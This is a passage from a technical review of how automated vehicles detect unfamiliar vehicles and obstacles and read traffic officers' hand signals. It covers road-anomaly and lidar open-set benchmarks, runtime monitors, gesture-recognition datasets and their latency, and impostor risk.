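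Knowledge from language can also help a detector that doesn't have to name the object. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised average precision on a benchmark of small objects on the road to 69.5, from 46.0 for the earlier method it builds on. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, with a maximum of 100.

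### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Lidar can detect that something occupies a space without classifying it. A simple system removes the ground points, groups nearby points among the rest, and treats each group as an obstacle. An occupancy grid instead divides the space around the vehicle into cells. The system marks a cell as occupied if a laser pulse returns from it and as free if pulses pass through it. Cells that no pulse reaches remain unknown.

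To be detected this way, a new vehicle has to be solid, large enough to return several lidar pulses, and separate from its surroundings, but it doesn't have to look strange. A parade float or a towed pickup easily meets these conditions, while a thin tow bar, a low empty trailer or a crane arm above the lidar's field of view may not. Two vehicles joined by a rope can also appear as separate obstacles with a free gap between them.

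Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) note in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that the usual methods of removing the ground are sensitive to their settings, give noisy results and miss many smaller objects. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) proposes a learned alternative that groups points into objects the same way for every class, known or unknown.

### Falling false-alarm rates on road-anomaly benchmarks

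Most published results come from benchmarks that count how many pixels a detector flags correctly. Fishyscapes has a "Static" part, with objects digitally added to street images, and a "Lost and Found" part, with real items placed on roads. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) uses only real images. Its anomaly track has 100 web images of strange objects, and its obstacle track shows objects on the road ahead. The 2019 image-resynthesis study introduced RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images showing things such as animals, rocks, lost tyres and construction equipment.

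The rates below are false-alarm rates at a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels. The Fishyscapes figures come from a comparison in *OoDDINO* (2025), and the others from Mu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Oldest method compared | Lowest rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 23.31% (2017) | 0.27% (2025) |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 10.36% (2017) | 0.06% (2025) |
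| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 40.80% (2022) | 1.98% (2024) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 12.70% (2022) | 0.05% (2025) |
| RoadAnomaly | 44.58% (2022) | 3.96% (2026) |

Progress has been rapid, but a rate of a few per cent still allows many false positives. In a RoadAnomaly image of 1280 by 720 pixels, a rate of 3.96% allows up to about 36,500 falsely flagged pixels, enough to fill a square of 191 by 191 pixels.

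Good results on one benchmark also predict little about results on another. PixOOD, a method from 2026, has a false-alarm rate of 0.54% on Lost and Found but 54.33% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Mu and colleagues' own method does worse on Lost and Found, at 11.58%, than on the anomaly track, at 2.51%. They attribute their weaker result to the many tiny, isolated objects in Lost and Found, which a method that relies on the layout of the scene tends to overlook. A developer who compared the two methods on only one benchmark could easily choose the wrong one for detecting unfamiliar vehicles.

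Mu and colleagues also criticise how researchers train such detectors. A common technique pastes objects from unrelated photographs into street images, which can teach the detector to look for unfamiliar texture instead of things that don't belong on the road. Their main concern is traffic cones and rubbish bins, which are normal beside the road but dangerous in a lane. They therefore made over 6,000 training images by moving such objects from the background of a street scene onto the road. The criticism applies to vehicles too, because a new kind of vehicle usually has the same paint, glass and rubber as the old kinds. A detector that relies on texture may therefore find a sofa on the road more easily than a new delivery robot.

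CODA, another benchmark, collects rare objects from existing driving datasets and marks them with boxes. Nekrasov and colleagues point out that some of its anomalies, such as cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data. CODA therefore doesn't reliably test whether a model can detect objects it has never encountered.

### Withholding real vehicle classes

A better experiment withholds a vehicle class from training on a labelled driving dataset, then tests whether the detector flags that class in the test data. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data*, did this with two lidar datasets. They withheld construction vehicles, trailers, barriers and traffic cones in nuScenes, and the class "other vehicle" in SemanticKITTI.

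The DOSS network has separate branches for naming known classes and detecting unknown ones. The detection branch learns to place the features of known classes on the surface of a sphere and all other features near its centre. The system labels a small block of space as unknown if the largest value in its feature vector is below a threshold.

| Unknown classes | Method | AUROC (maximum 100) | Average precision (maximum 100) |
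|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: four classes | Highest class probability | 75.6 | 4.0 |
| nuScenes: four classes | DOSS | 89.9 | 51.8 |
| SemanticKITTI: other vehicles | Highest class probability | 72.2 | 5.2 |
| SemanticKITTI: other vehicles | DOSS | 87.6 | 50.6 |

The simple confidence score barely works. Its AUROC is moderate, in the seventies, but its average precision is only 4 or 5, which means that nearly all its flags are false. Deng and colleagues also show an example in which an ordinary network labels a construction vehicle as known classes. DOSS detects unfamiliar vehicles far better, and it labels the known classes about as well as the ordinary network does, with an average overlap between predicted and true regions of 57.9 on nuScenes against 57.7.

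The nuScenes test combines vehicles with roadside objects, so its result is weaker evidence about vehicles than it seems. *SalienDet* (2023) reports 9,842 labelled construction vehicles and trailers in nuImages, the image-detection part of nuScenes, compared with 176,148 barriers and cones. If the lidar data have similar proportions, only about 5% of the unknown objects are vehicles. Vehicles are larger and return more points each, so they account for more than 5% of the score, but a detector could still do well on the combined test and poorly on excavators. The similar result on SemanticKITTI is better evidence that the method works on vehicles, because that test contains only vehicles.

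It is also unclear how unfamiliar the withheld classes were. Deng and colleagues kept data from these classes out of training, but the training formula also pulls the features of blocks outside the known classes towards the centre. Presumably these blocks come from unlabelled parts of the scans. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that open-set methods which learn from unknown objects in unlabelled regions may not generalise well to real situations.

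*Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) explicitly treats trailers, barriers and cones as unknown objects during training, then evaluates on other unknowns, including buses, construction vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. This is similar to a developer having examples of some strange vehicles but not of the next one the car will encounter.

Labeling choices can also prevent the vehicles of interest from being tested as unfamiliar. *SalienDet* merges emergency vehicles into "car" before it withholds any class, so a fire engine counts as familiar. None of these experiments withholds an e-scooter class.

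Auto-rickshaws have received more attention as a labelling problem than as a test of detection. *BMD-45* (2026), an Indian traffic-camera dataset, has separate classes for auto-rickshaws and tempo-travellers, a type of minibus, which Western benchmarks lack. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats images from the German-made Cityscapes dataset as familiar and images from Indian roads as new. But the Indian images differ in more than their vehicles. *IDD* (2018), which introduced the Indian dataset, lists muddy road edges, billboards, worn cars and changing light as well as auto-rickshaws, so a monitor can flag an image as new without detecting the auto-rickshaw in it.

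### Lidar tests on real objects, and their delay

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 lidar sequences with unexpected objects, such as a computer monitor and a surfboard. They staged 68 of the sequences on quiet roads. Most of the objects are less than a metre tall and return fewer than 50 lidar points on average. The known-class models they tested tended to label these objects as familiar with high confidence. A lorry-sized machine would return many more points at the same distance, so models may do better on large vehicles than this result suggests. The result is more relevant to a small delivery robot or a distant e-scooter.

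In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on 12,661 lidar scans with matching camera images from clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions. The models learned 19 known classes without any examples of the unknown objects, which include boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping carts. Mosco and colleagues' LIDO had the best AUROC, 91.70 out of 100, but when set to catch 95% of the unknown points, it also flagged 32.66% of the known ones.

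To measure how LIDO would perform in use, Yan and colleagues set a threshold on separate validation scenes and applied it to the test scenes. The overlap between the points LIDO flagged and the truly unknown points was only 1.07%. Unless LIDO missed nearly all the unknown objects, about one in 93 of the points it flagged belonged to an unknown object. The flags also overwrote correct labels, so LIDO's average overlap for the known classes fell from 40.99% without flags to 22.98% with them.

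The simple scores depended heavily on the network used. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 79.43 with one network and 26.35 with another. Random guessing gives 50, so the second network usually assigned higher confidence to unknown objects than to known ones. Adding camera images didn't consistently help.

The unknown objects in DriveOSS are not vehicles, but one of its 19 known classes is "other vehicle", which covers vehicles other than cars, lorries, bicycles and motorcycles. With flags applied, no method had an overlap above 2.5% for this class, whereas the best result for cars was 53%. The class may be rare in the test scenes, and false flags account for some of the loss. Still, the models did not recognise these vehicles reliably, even with a label and some training examples.

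Processing each scan causes a delay, but computing the novelty score accounts for little of it. Yan and colleagues measured 51 to 180 milliseconds per scan on a powerful desktop graphics card, including at most 0.25 milliseconds to compute the added scores. LIDO took 68 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 metres in 51 milliseconds and 2.5 metres in 180. Deng and colleagues' DOSS processed 2.58 scans per second on a laptop graphics card, or one every 388 milliseconds, in which a car at the same speed travels 5.4 metres. Neither experiment used a vehicle's own computer, and the timings exclude the time the rest of the system needs to react.

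Some of the most accurate camera-based methods run several large models one after another. Mu and colleagues consider this too slow for real-time driving. Their example is OoDDINO, which had the lowest false-alarm rates in the Fishyscapes comparison. Their own method uses a single model to avoid the delay.

### How a runtime monitor works beside perception

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the perception model while the vehicle drives. Ferreira and colleagues explain that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but not its perception of the surroundings, which is unsafe if that perception relies on machine learning. A perception monitor can examine the sensor input, the model's internal features or its output. An autoencoder can work on the input alone, a prototype method needs the features, and a confidence score needs only the output. A developer can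 replace the perception model without redesigning a monitor that uses only the input.

The type of information the monitor passes to the planner matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. With a single novelty value for the whole scene, the planner can be more careful but can't locate the problem. Ranjbar and colleagues suggest that the system should then rely less on its predictions and make more conservative control decisions, which could mean driving more slowly and leaving larger gaps. If the monitor passes on a region with a position and size, the planner can also steer around it. To provide such a region, the monitor has to combine flagged pixels or points into whole objects. *OoDIS* (2024) tests this ability on 787 images from Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, because a pixel score can be high even if the detector merges two objects or breaks one into pieces.

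Rausch and colleagues describe a design with two monitors. One checks whether the situation is familiar from development. The other calculates which actions would be safe and checks that the vehicle's chosen action is among them. If either finds a problem, another component brings the system to a safe state, for example by limiting what it may do, and the vehicle records the data for developers. Engineers have tried the action monitor with a prototype motorway system and data from German motorways. The familiarity monitor had been tested only on the handwritten digits.

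Ferreira and colleagues argue that the reaction to an object outside the label set should not depend on a better classification, because the model has no correct label to give. The planner needs a rule that works without a class. In their example of an industrial robot, the monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects. A car could apply the same rule to every occupied cell in its path. At 50 km/h, it would need about 23 metres to stop if it started braking after half a second and slowed by 6 m/s².

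Ferreira and colleagues think a car that stops for every object it senses is too conservative, since it should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. False alarms make this worse, and a car that braked for every point LIDO flagged in DriveOSS would hardly be able to drive. It therefore seems sensible to use lidar to determine where the car must not go, and to use the novelty flag only to increase the safety margin around an obstacle that other sensors confirm.

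### Finding a vehicle without knowing how it will move

A detector can outline a new vehicle perfectly without providing any information about where it will be in three seconds. The benchmarks hardly test this, and none scores a predicted path. DriveOSS evaluates single scans, and Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately exclude unexpected driver behaviour. Yet new types of vehicle often move in unfamiliar ways. *IDD* notes that auto-rickshaws behave very differently from cars. An excavator can swing its arm into the next lane while its tracks stand still, and a long trailer can cut across a corner that the towing lorry avoids.

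One reply is that an object's size, position and tracked speed are enough to avoid hitting it, whatever its label. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* describes early work that separated objects in each scan and tracked them before classifying them as car, cyclist, pedestrian or "other". An object classified as "other" still had a track that a planner could use.

The range of positions an unidentified object could reach grows quickly with time. Suppose the object moves along a cycle path at 25 km/h and can speed up or brake by at most 3 m/s². After t seconds, it can be up to ½ × 3 × t² metres ahead of or behind the position predicted from constant speed. The difference is at most 1.5 metres after one second and 6 metres after two, so the planner has to keep a stretch of 12 metres free at two seconds. After four seconds, the object could be anywhere from 8 metres beyond its starting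 point, if it brakes to a stop, to 52 metres beyond it, a stretch of 44 metres.

The far end of that stretch is calculated for an object that has accelerated to 68 km/h. If the object were identified as an e-scooter limited to 25 km/h, the stretch would shrink to about 20 metres. So size, speed and tracking can be enough to avoid a collision in the next second or two, while the class becomes more valuable for longer-term decisions, such as whether to turn across the cycle path. A planner without the class can still keep the car safe by waiting, but the car will drive more slowly and may block the traffic behind it.

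Measuring speed also takes time. Suppose each position has a typical error of 20 centimetres and the lidar scans ten times a second. If the errors are independent, the speed calculated from two successive scans has a typical error of about 2.8 m/s, which is the difference in speed between a walker and a slow cyclist. After 0.4 seconds, comparing the first and last positions reduces the error to about 0.7 m/s. A longer track doesn't help with an excavator at rest, because the measured speed remains zero until the arm starts to swing.

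The reply also covers only collisions. A car that tracks an unfamiliar fire engine accurately may avoid hitting it but still fail to give way. An officer standing in a junction is easy to detect and drive around, but the car can't work out from the officer's size, position and speed whether it may go.

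## Experiments on reading a traffic officer's signals

To obey an officer at a junction, a car has to interpret the officer's arm signals. Researchers usually treat this as gesture recognition, in which a model assigns a stretch of movement to a category such as "stop" or "left turn". Several systems have reached accuracies between 87% and 97%, but those figures measure only part of the task.

### Five questions behind a raised arm

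Before an ADS acts on a raised arm, it has to answer five questions:

- Is this person authorised to direct traffic?
- Is the signal meant for this vehicle?
- Which command is it?
- Does it override the traffic light?
- When does it end?

Mishra, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Authorized Traffic Controller Hand Gesture Recognition for Situation-Aware Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a street where the light is green but a traffic controller signals "stop" because of a large pothole. Nearby, one pedestrian waves to a friend, another gestures while checking a phone, and a cyclist waves too. The car has to pick out the controller's gesture, read it correctly, and obey it instead of the green light until the controller lets the traffic go.

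A high score on one question is weak evidence that a system can do the whole task, because one wrong answer can be enough to cause a mistake. If each answer were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all five would be right in only 77% of cases. At 99% each, all five would be right in 95% of cases. Real errors probably overlap, because darkness or distance makes several questions harder at once, so the combined result may be somewhat better.

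### From body keypoints to a command

Most recognisers reduce the camera image to a stick figure before classifying the signal. Zhang, He and Wang (2020), in *Visual Recognition of Chinese Traffic Police Gestures*, used an early form of this method. One network, a pose estimator, located the officer's joints in the image. The system then calculated the relative lengths of the limbs and their angles to the vertical, and an LSTM, a network with a memory, extracted the pattern of changes over time.

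*RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) describes a recent system for reading Chinese police gestures. For each of 17 joints, it stores two image coordinates, a confidence value and the change in each coordinate since the previous frame. This reduces each frame from more than a million pixels to 85 numbers. The system also centres the coordinates on the torso and divides them by the torso's size, so the same pose gives roughly the same numbers at 10 metres and at 20.

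The joints then form a graph, a set of points with connections between them. In each layer of the network, every joint's features become a weighted mix of its own and those of the joints connected to it. If the connections follow only the bones, information from one hand reaches the other only by way of both arms and shoulders. *Chinese Traffic Police Gesture Recognition Based on Graph Convolutional Network* (2021) criticises such graphs for losing global information about the gesture. Li and colleagues add up three sets of connections:

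A = A_s + αA_u + β softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

A_s contains the bones, and A_u strengthens the links among shoulders, elbows and wrists. The last term calculates further links from the pose itself, where Q and K are learned descriptions of the joints and d is their length. The weights α and β control how much the added links count. The model also reduces the influence of joints that the pose estimator located with low confidence or that jump implausibly between frames. Another network combines successive skeletons, and a classifier gives each command a probability.

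Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, chose skeletons because they do not depend on a person's appearance, which should help a model generalise to any traffic controller. But a skeleton also leaves out the uniform, so if the recogniser receives only a skeleton, another component has to check whether the person is authorised.

### Recognising a gesture before it ends

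A classifier that labels a finished clip receives the whole movement, from the first skeleton x_1 to the last one x_T. It can use the way an arm came down to decide what the arm meant while it was up. A car needs an answer y_t at every moment, from past frames only:

y_t = f(x_1, …, x_t)

This is called causal recognition, and it is harder because the start of each gesture isn't marked and an arm moving into one signal can pass through the position of another. A model that answers at once will also sometimes have to change its answer, but waiting for more frames delays the response. RSC-GestureNet produces an output every four frames, or every 0.27 seconds at 15 frames a second. Requiring three matching outputs would add 0.53 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels about 6 metres.

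Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on a version of their model. With a rule that suppresses unstable outputs, the model took 0.17 seconds on average to give the correct command. Without the rule it took 0.09 seconds, but its output switched 1.6 times a second.

The experiments by Wiederer and colleagues give a rough idea of how much later frames help a model recognize signals. The researchers measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's "stop" outputs that are correct, for example) and recall (the share of real stops that it finds), so a low value of either pulls it down. On people who were not in the training data, an ordinary LSTM had an F1 of 68.6 out of 100, and a bidirectional LSTM, which also reads a sequence backwards, had 78.5. The same change did not help another type of network, whose F1 went from 70.5 to 69.0. Wiederer and colleagues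 state that their models do not assume access to future frames. That would hold for a bidirectional network only if it read windows ending at the present, so its score may overestimate what a car could achieve.

### Datasets with acted officers

Wiederer and colleagues recorded their dataset, TCG, away from traffic because they could not stage scenes on public roads. They marked out junctions with coloured discs and had five people direct ten traffic situations five times each. The 250 sequences total 140 minutes. Each person wore a suit of motion sensors, which gave exact joint positions but no video. The labels are "stop", "go", "clear" and "inactive". The "inactive" label includes distracting movements such as looking at a watch or putting on sunglasses.

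TCG's most useful feature is that its labels depend on the viewpoint. The same gesture can mean "stop" for drivers facing the officer and "go" for drivers on the crossing road, so the researchers converted each sequence into the coordinates of the vehicles involved, an average of 2.2 vehicles per sequence. When they trained models on three directions of approach and tested them on the remaining one, the best F1 score was 77.1.

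Wiederer and colleagues also tested the models on five video sequences of a controller at a T-junction. The joints came from a pose estimator instead of a motion-capture suit, and the best F1 was only 62.2, with a standard deviation of 15.2. One convolutional network's score fell from 74.2 on the motion-capture data to 35.2 on the videos. They attribute the drop to errors in the estimated joints. One of the dataset's actors appears in the videos, so they retrained the models without that person's data. The tests may still have been easier than an encounter with a real officer.

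The best-known Chinese collection has a similar weakness. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset TPGR as 21 acted videos of eight commands in unrealistic settings, with labels that lag behind the gestures. Li and colleagues use a collection called CTPGesture, which also covers eight commands and is probably the same material under another name. The evidence is circumstantial. They credit CTPGesture to a repository of the GitHub user zc402, whose account also offers a program called "Chinese Traffic Police Gesture Recognizer". The release they used, version 1, may also differ from what Huang and colleagues examined.

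The 2021 study of graph networks used recordings of police officers on duty on city roads, which are more realistic than acted signals. They show natural movements and backgrounds, but researchers cannot choose which commands occur. When the signals are acted, researchers can collect enough examples of each command, including those that officers seldom use.

### RSC-GestureNet and its option to abstain

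Li and colleagues published their results in August 2026. They used all of CTPGesture version 1, which contains 134,424 labelled frames, or about two and a half hours of video. The model receives 32 frames at a time, covering 2.1 seconds, and has to identify the command in force at the last frame. It chooses among nine classes: stop, forward, left turn, left-turn waiting, right turn, lane changing, slow down, pull over and no command. The researchers set all thresholds on training data and used the official test videos only for the final evaluation.

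The model can also abstain. It issues a command only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and its last K outputs agree. Abstaining differs from the class "no command", which is a confident prediction that the officer is not signalling. A planner could, for instance, follow the lights after "no command" and slow down after an abstention. In the main test, however, the threshold was 0.51 and K was 1, so the agreement condition had no effect and only a rather low confidence threshold remained.

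| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (maximum 100) | Delay to correct command (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no command" | 56.6 | 8.0 | – |
| Simple temporal network, calibrated | 93.0 | 91.2 | 0.21 |
| RSC-GestureNet | 93.3 | 91.7 | 0.15 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare commands count as much as common ones. This is necessary because a model that made no use of the officer's signals would still be right more than half the time, as the first row shows. The second row shows that a much simpler network does nearly as well once its confidence values are calibrated, meaning adjusted to match how often it is right. The gain in macro-F1 over the strongest calibrated version was not statistically significant (p = 0.066), but the gain in accuracy was.

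The model's confidence does help identify errors. Withholding the least certain 10% of outputs lowers the error rate from 6.7% to 3.2%. The benefit depends on when the model abstains. Half a second without an output while an officer changes signals matters little to a waiting car but a lot to one approaching at speed.

The 0.15-second delay also understates the full response time. Li and colleagues measure it from the labelled change of command and exclude the time for decoding video, finding the joints and planning. If CTPGesture is the collection with lagging labels, the measurement starts after the arm has begun to move. They also count a command as early if it arrives within ten outputs, which the model achieved for 98.8% of changes. But ten outputs take 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels almost 30 metres.

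The model performed worst on "stop", with an F1 of 85.7. Of 513 test windows in which the officer signalled "stop", the model labelled about 44 as "no command" and only about 3 as some other command. Li and colleagues had added a training penalty for confusing "stop" with a command to move, and they regard the remaining errors as less harmful. But if the planner follows the traffic lights whenever it receives "no command", a missed "stop" at a green light has the same effect as a false "go".

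The model also often detected commands that weren't there, in about 6% of the windows without a command, or roughly 14 times a minute at its output rate. Many of these errors probably fall at the start or end of real gestures. A threshold stricter than 0.51 would presumably remove some of them, but also some correct detections.

### Where "97% in 0.625 seconds" comes from

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of problems with stopped automated vehicles, mentions a system that correctly interpreted a traffic controller's signals almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide. Both figures come from Mishra and colleagues, who use them in a narrower sense.

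The exact accuracy is 96.70%, measured on single video frames. The system misread 1,163 of 35,291 frames, mostly at the start or end of a gesture. Mishra and colleagues report that it recognised every complete gesture correctly, but do not say how many there were. The test video lasted 24.5 minutes at 24 frames a second, or about 35,280 frames, so practically all of it must have shown gestures. The classifier also had six outputs for six gestures and none for "no command". The accuracy figure therefore does not measure how often the system would detect a command when a person is moving but not giving one.

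The 0.625 seconds is the interval between the two frames that the system compares to detect movement, or 15 frames of the video. Computation took 0.432 seconds on a small onboard computer: 0.138 to find the controller, 0.250 to model the hands and 0.044 to classify the gesture. Mishra and colleagues treat 0.625 seconds as the total time, since the computer finishes one comparison before the next frame is due.

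At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a car travels about 7 metres in 0.625 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² would take another 10 metres. If the system has to wait for the second frame and then process it, the two times add up to 1.06 seconds, and the car travels almost 12 metres before the system produces a result. Elsewhere in the paper the interval between frames is one second, which would add about 4 metres more. These distances matter when a car turns a corner and the officer is directly ahead, but they are not alarming if the officer is visible from far away.

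The system's main technical contribution is a way to tell the palm of a gloved hand from the back. The two sides can mean different things, and gloves hide the texture that distinguishes them. In one example, an ordinary hand detector gave the same answer for both gloved hands. Mishra and colleagues fit a three-dimensional model to each hand, so the system can determine from the hand's shape which way the palm faces.

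### Gestures of ordinary pedestrians

People without authority use many of the same movements as the police. In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) tested how well a classifier can tell these movements apart. They selected 180 outdoor clips, cropped to one person and trimmed to the frames that contain the gesture. The classes were "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and "no gesture". They calculated 76 features from each clip, such as a hand's average height and its speed, and gave them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

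The classifier identified 87% of all clips correctly, but only 71% of the "stop" clips. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 54 clips, including 17 "stop" clips, 12 of which were classified correctly. With so few clips, two or three more or fewer correct classifications would change the result noticeably. Using position alone, the classifier identified 59% of the "stop" clips, because a hand raised to stop a car resembles a hand raised in thanks. Adding speed helped, since people usually wave when they greet.

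Mahdi and colleagues averaged these features over the trimmed clip, so the classifier was in effect given the start and end of the gesture, which a car would have to detect. The most useful feature in the combined test was the speed of the left hand, which they attribute to the pedestrians being on the right side of the road. A classifier that relies on this feature might do worse with people on the other side.

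### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and a written question as input and produces a text answer. These models are trained on very large collections of captioned pictures, so they might recognize gestures that no traffic dataset contains. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested three of them without additional training. One actor performed eight gestures indoors, against a white wall and one to two metres from the camera. The researchers cut the videos into 62 eight-frame clips of about 0.27 seconds each and asked the models to choose from nine classes.

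| Source of the answer | Accuracy | F1 (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Captions by human drivers | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Two of the models each gave a single answer for most of the 62 pieces. Qwen2 chose "stop" for 56, and VideoLLaMA2 chose "hail", the gesture for calling a taxi, for 53. A car that relied on Qwen2 would stop for nearly every officer, including those waving it on.

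The test was easy in some respects, with no traffic, bad light or second person. But each piece of video lasted only a quarter of a second, which is short for a gesture that can last several seconds, and the human captions also led to the wrong class in over a quarter of cases. One driver described pushing palms, which meant "reverse", as something like a signal to stop or slow down. None of the models recognised "reverse" even when shown the whole video, so the short pieces were not the only problem.

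These models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the larger models that developers can use now. Bossen and colleagues did informally test ChatGPT-4o on single images. It came close to recognising a man's "stop" gesture, but also reported that a girl was raising an arm when both her arms were at her sides. An invented gesture like this could be more dangerous than a missed one, because it might send a car through a red light.

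Bossen and colleagues also published 18 videos of real police officers directing traffic at a bicycle race, filmed by a Tesla's cameras. Some show several officers guiding cars past a blocked intersection, and others show a single idle officer beside a few cones. These videos are closer to the real task than any of the acted tests, but the researchers published them without labels and did not score any model on them.

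### What the tests left out

All five experiments tested which command a person was giving. They covered the other questions thinly or not at all.

| Experiment | Authorised? | Meant for this vehicle? | Which command? | Overrides the light? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiederer and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, 4 classes | No | End of gesture only |
| Mishra and colleagues | Examples only | No | Yes, 6 classes | No | No |
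| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes, 9 classes | No | End of gesture only |
| Mahdi and colleagues | No | No | Yes, 4 classes | No | No |
| Bossen and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes, 9 classes | No | No |

The TCG labels identify which direction of approach the officer is addressing, so a model could predict them correctly and still fail to tell which of several cars in the same queue the officer is pointing at. Bossen and colleagues included gestures that stop the viewer and wave others through, and counted only the part meant for the viewer as correct.

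None of the experiments tested a traffic light that conflicted with an officer's signals. Such an experiment seems unnecessary for a system with a separate planner, because a programmer can program the planner to follow the law, which ranks the officer above the light. This assumes the system can reliably tell whether the person has authority, whom they are addressing and what they are commanding. An end-to-end network has no such place for a rule and has to learn the ranking from examples. Bossen and colleagues point out that when an officer waves traffic through on green, it is unclear from the recording whether drivers moved because of the light or the wave. A network can learn the difference only from recordings in which the two conflict, and these are the rarest.

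The end of a command is harder to determine than the end of a gesture. An officer may stop one lane, lower the arm and turn to the next lane, and the first lane still has to wait. The label "inactive" or "no command" correctly describes the officer's arms at that moment, but not what the driver may do. The same label also covers an idle officer who leaves the traffic to the lights. A recogniser with perfect scores on these datasets could therefore release a car too early. The system around it has to keep the last command in force until the officer gives a new one or clearly hands control back to the lights. In a collision in Austin, an ADS read an officer's command correctly but then did not keep to it.

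### Other countries and improvised signals

The datasets use different national signal systems. TCG has three commands and uses German signals, which are also common elsewhere in Europe. The Chinese dataset has eight commands, including separate signals for changing lanes and for waiting to turn left. A model trained on TCG has no output for "pull over", so it would have to classify that signal as one of its three commands or as no command.

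Mishra and colleagues consider the differences between countries slight. They compared signals from India, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore and kept six common to all four. Because they tested only shared signals, their experiment doesn't measure the effect of the differences. Wiederer and colleagues, citing earlier work, expect signals to vary from country to country. None of the five experiments involved training a model on one country's signals and testing it on another's, which would show how much the variation matters.

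Officers also improvise. In TCG, the actors first used the official signals and could direct traffic as they liked in later repetitions. Wiederer and colleagues report no separate scores for those repetitions, so it is unclear how much harder improvised signals are. Their finer analysis suggests some difficulty, since models recognised "stop", which people mostly hold still, better than "go", which they mostly wave. When the researchers also split the commands by which hand was used and whether it moved, the best F1 on an unfamiliar person fell from 78.5 to 37.8. Driving often doesn't require that finer distinction, because a "go" with the left hand and one with both hands can mean the same thing.

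### Night, rain and distance

Li and colleagues simulated darkness by dimming recorded images, then ran the pose estimator on them again. RSC-GestureNet had a macro-F1 of 81.0 on the dimmed images and 88.0 on images with artificial motion blur, compared with 91.7 on the full, unaltered test set. The altered images came from only three videos, with 600 frames from each, so the comparison is approximate. Dimming an image doesn't reproduce headlight glare or the reflective strips on a vest.

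None of the experiments included rain. Tandon and colleagues note that it is unclear how well gesture recognition works in bad weather, in smoke or when the controller is partly hidden, all of which are common at emergency scenes. A wide raincoat can hide the elbows, and their positions in a pose estimator's output may then be guesses. Wiederer and colleagues excluded whistles and traffic paddles from their recordings, so their results don't cover an officer who signals with a lighted wand at night.

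Distance may be a more ordinary problem, because RSC-GestureNet shrinks each frame to at most 320 pixels a side before it looks for joints. If the camera covers 60 degrees, a frame 320 pixels wide has about 9 pixels per metre at 30 metres, so a 25-centimetre forearm is about 2 pixels long. The officer in the CTPGesture videos is evidently large enough, because the pose estimator found a body in 99.6% of frames. A car would have to find the officer first and then examine that part of the image at full resolution.

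### Impostors

Anyone can learn the signals and buy a yellow vest, and many people who are not police officers may lawfully direct traffic. Mishra and colleagues list construction workers, military police, private traffic controllers and, in South Korea, volunteers known as "best drivers". Their detector looks for authorised controllers before it reads any gesture, and it identified them correctly in a series of pictures taken from websites. The researchers report no error rate for the detector, and none of the pictures showed an impostor. In one picture, the detector accepted a uniformed mannequin at a highway site. This was intended, because road authorities use such mannequins to direct traffic, but a detector that accepts a mannequin because of its clothes would presumably also accept a person in a costume.

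Tandon and colleagues propose that perception should pass on two confidence values, one for the gesture and one for the legitimacy of the person making it. The planner could then ask for more certainty before some actions than before others. Suppose that wrongly crossing on red costs C and wrongly waiting costs W. Crossing is the better choice only if the probability p that the command is genuine and correctly understood satisfies

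p > C / (C + W)

If a wrong crossing is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait, p has to exceed 99.9%. None of the recognisers described here comes close to that on single outputs, even when it only has to identify the command. So a cautious ADS would often wait in front of a genuine officer who is waving it through, and would need remote assistance to move on.

A car needs much less certainty to obey a "stop" than a "go". Stopping for an impostor usually causes a short delay, and anyone can already hold up a driverless car by standing in front of it. It therefore makes sense for the car to stop for almost anyone who clearly signals it to, and to check a person's authority mainly before obeying a signal to go.

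## Driving tests in simulation and on recorded rare scenes

A car whose recogniser reads 93% of an officer's signals correctly can safely handle far more or far fewer than 93% of its encounters with officers. A perception score counts a missed "stop" signal at a red light, where the car was going to stop anyway, the same as one missed at a green light. The score also doesn't measure what the planner does after a signal is read correctly, so researchers have to test the driving itself.

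### Replayed logs and closed loops

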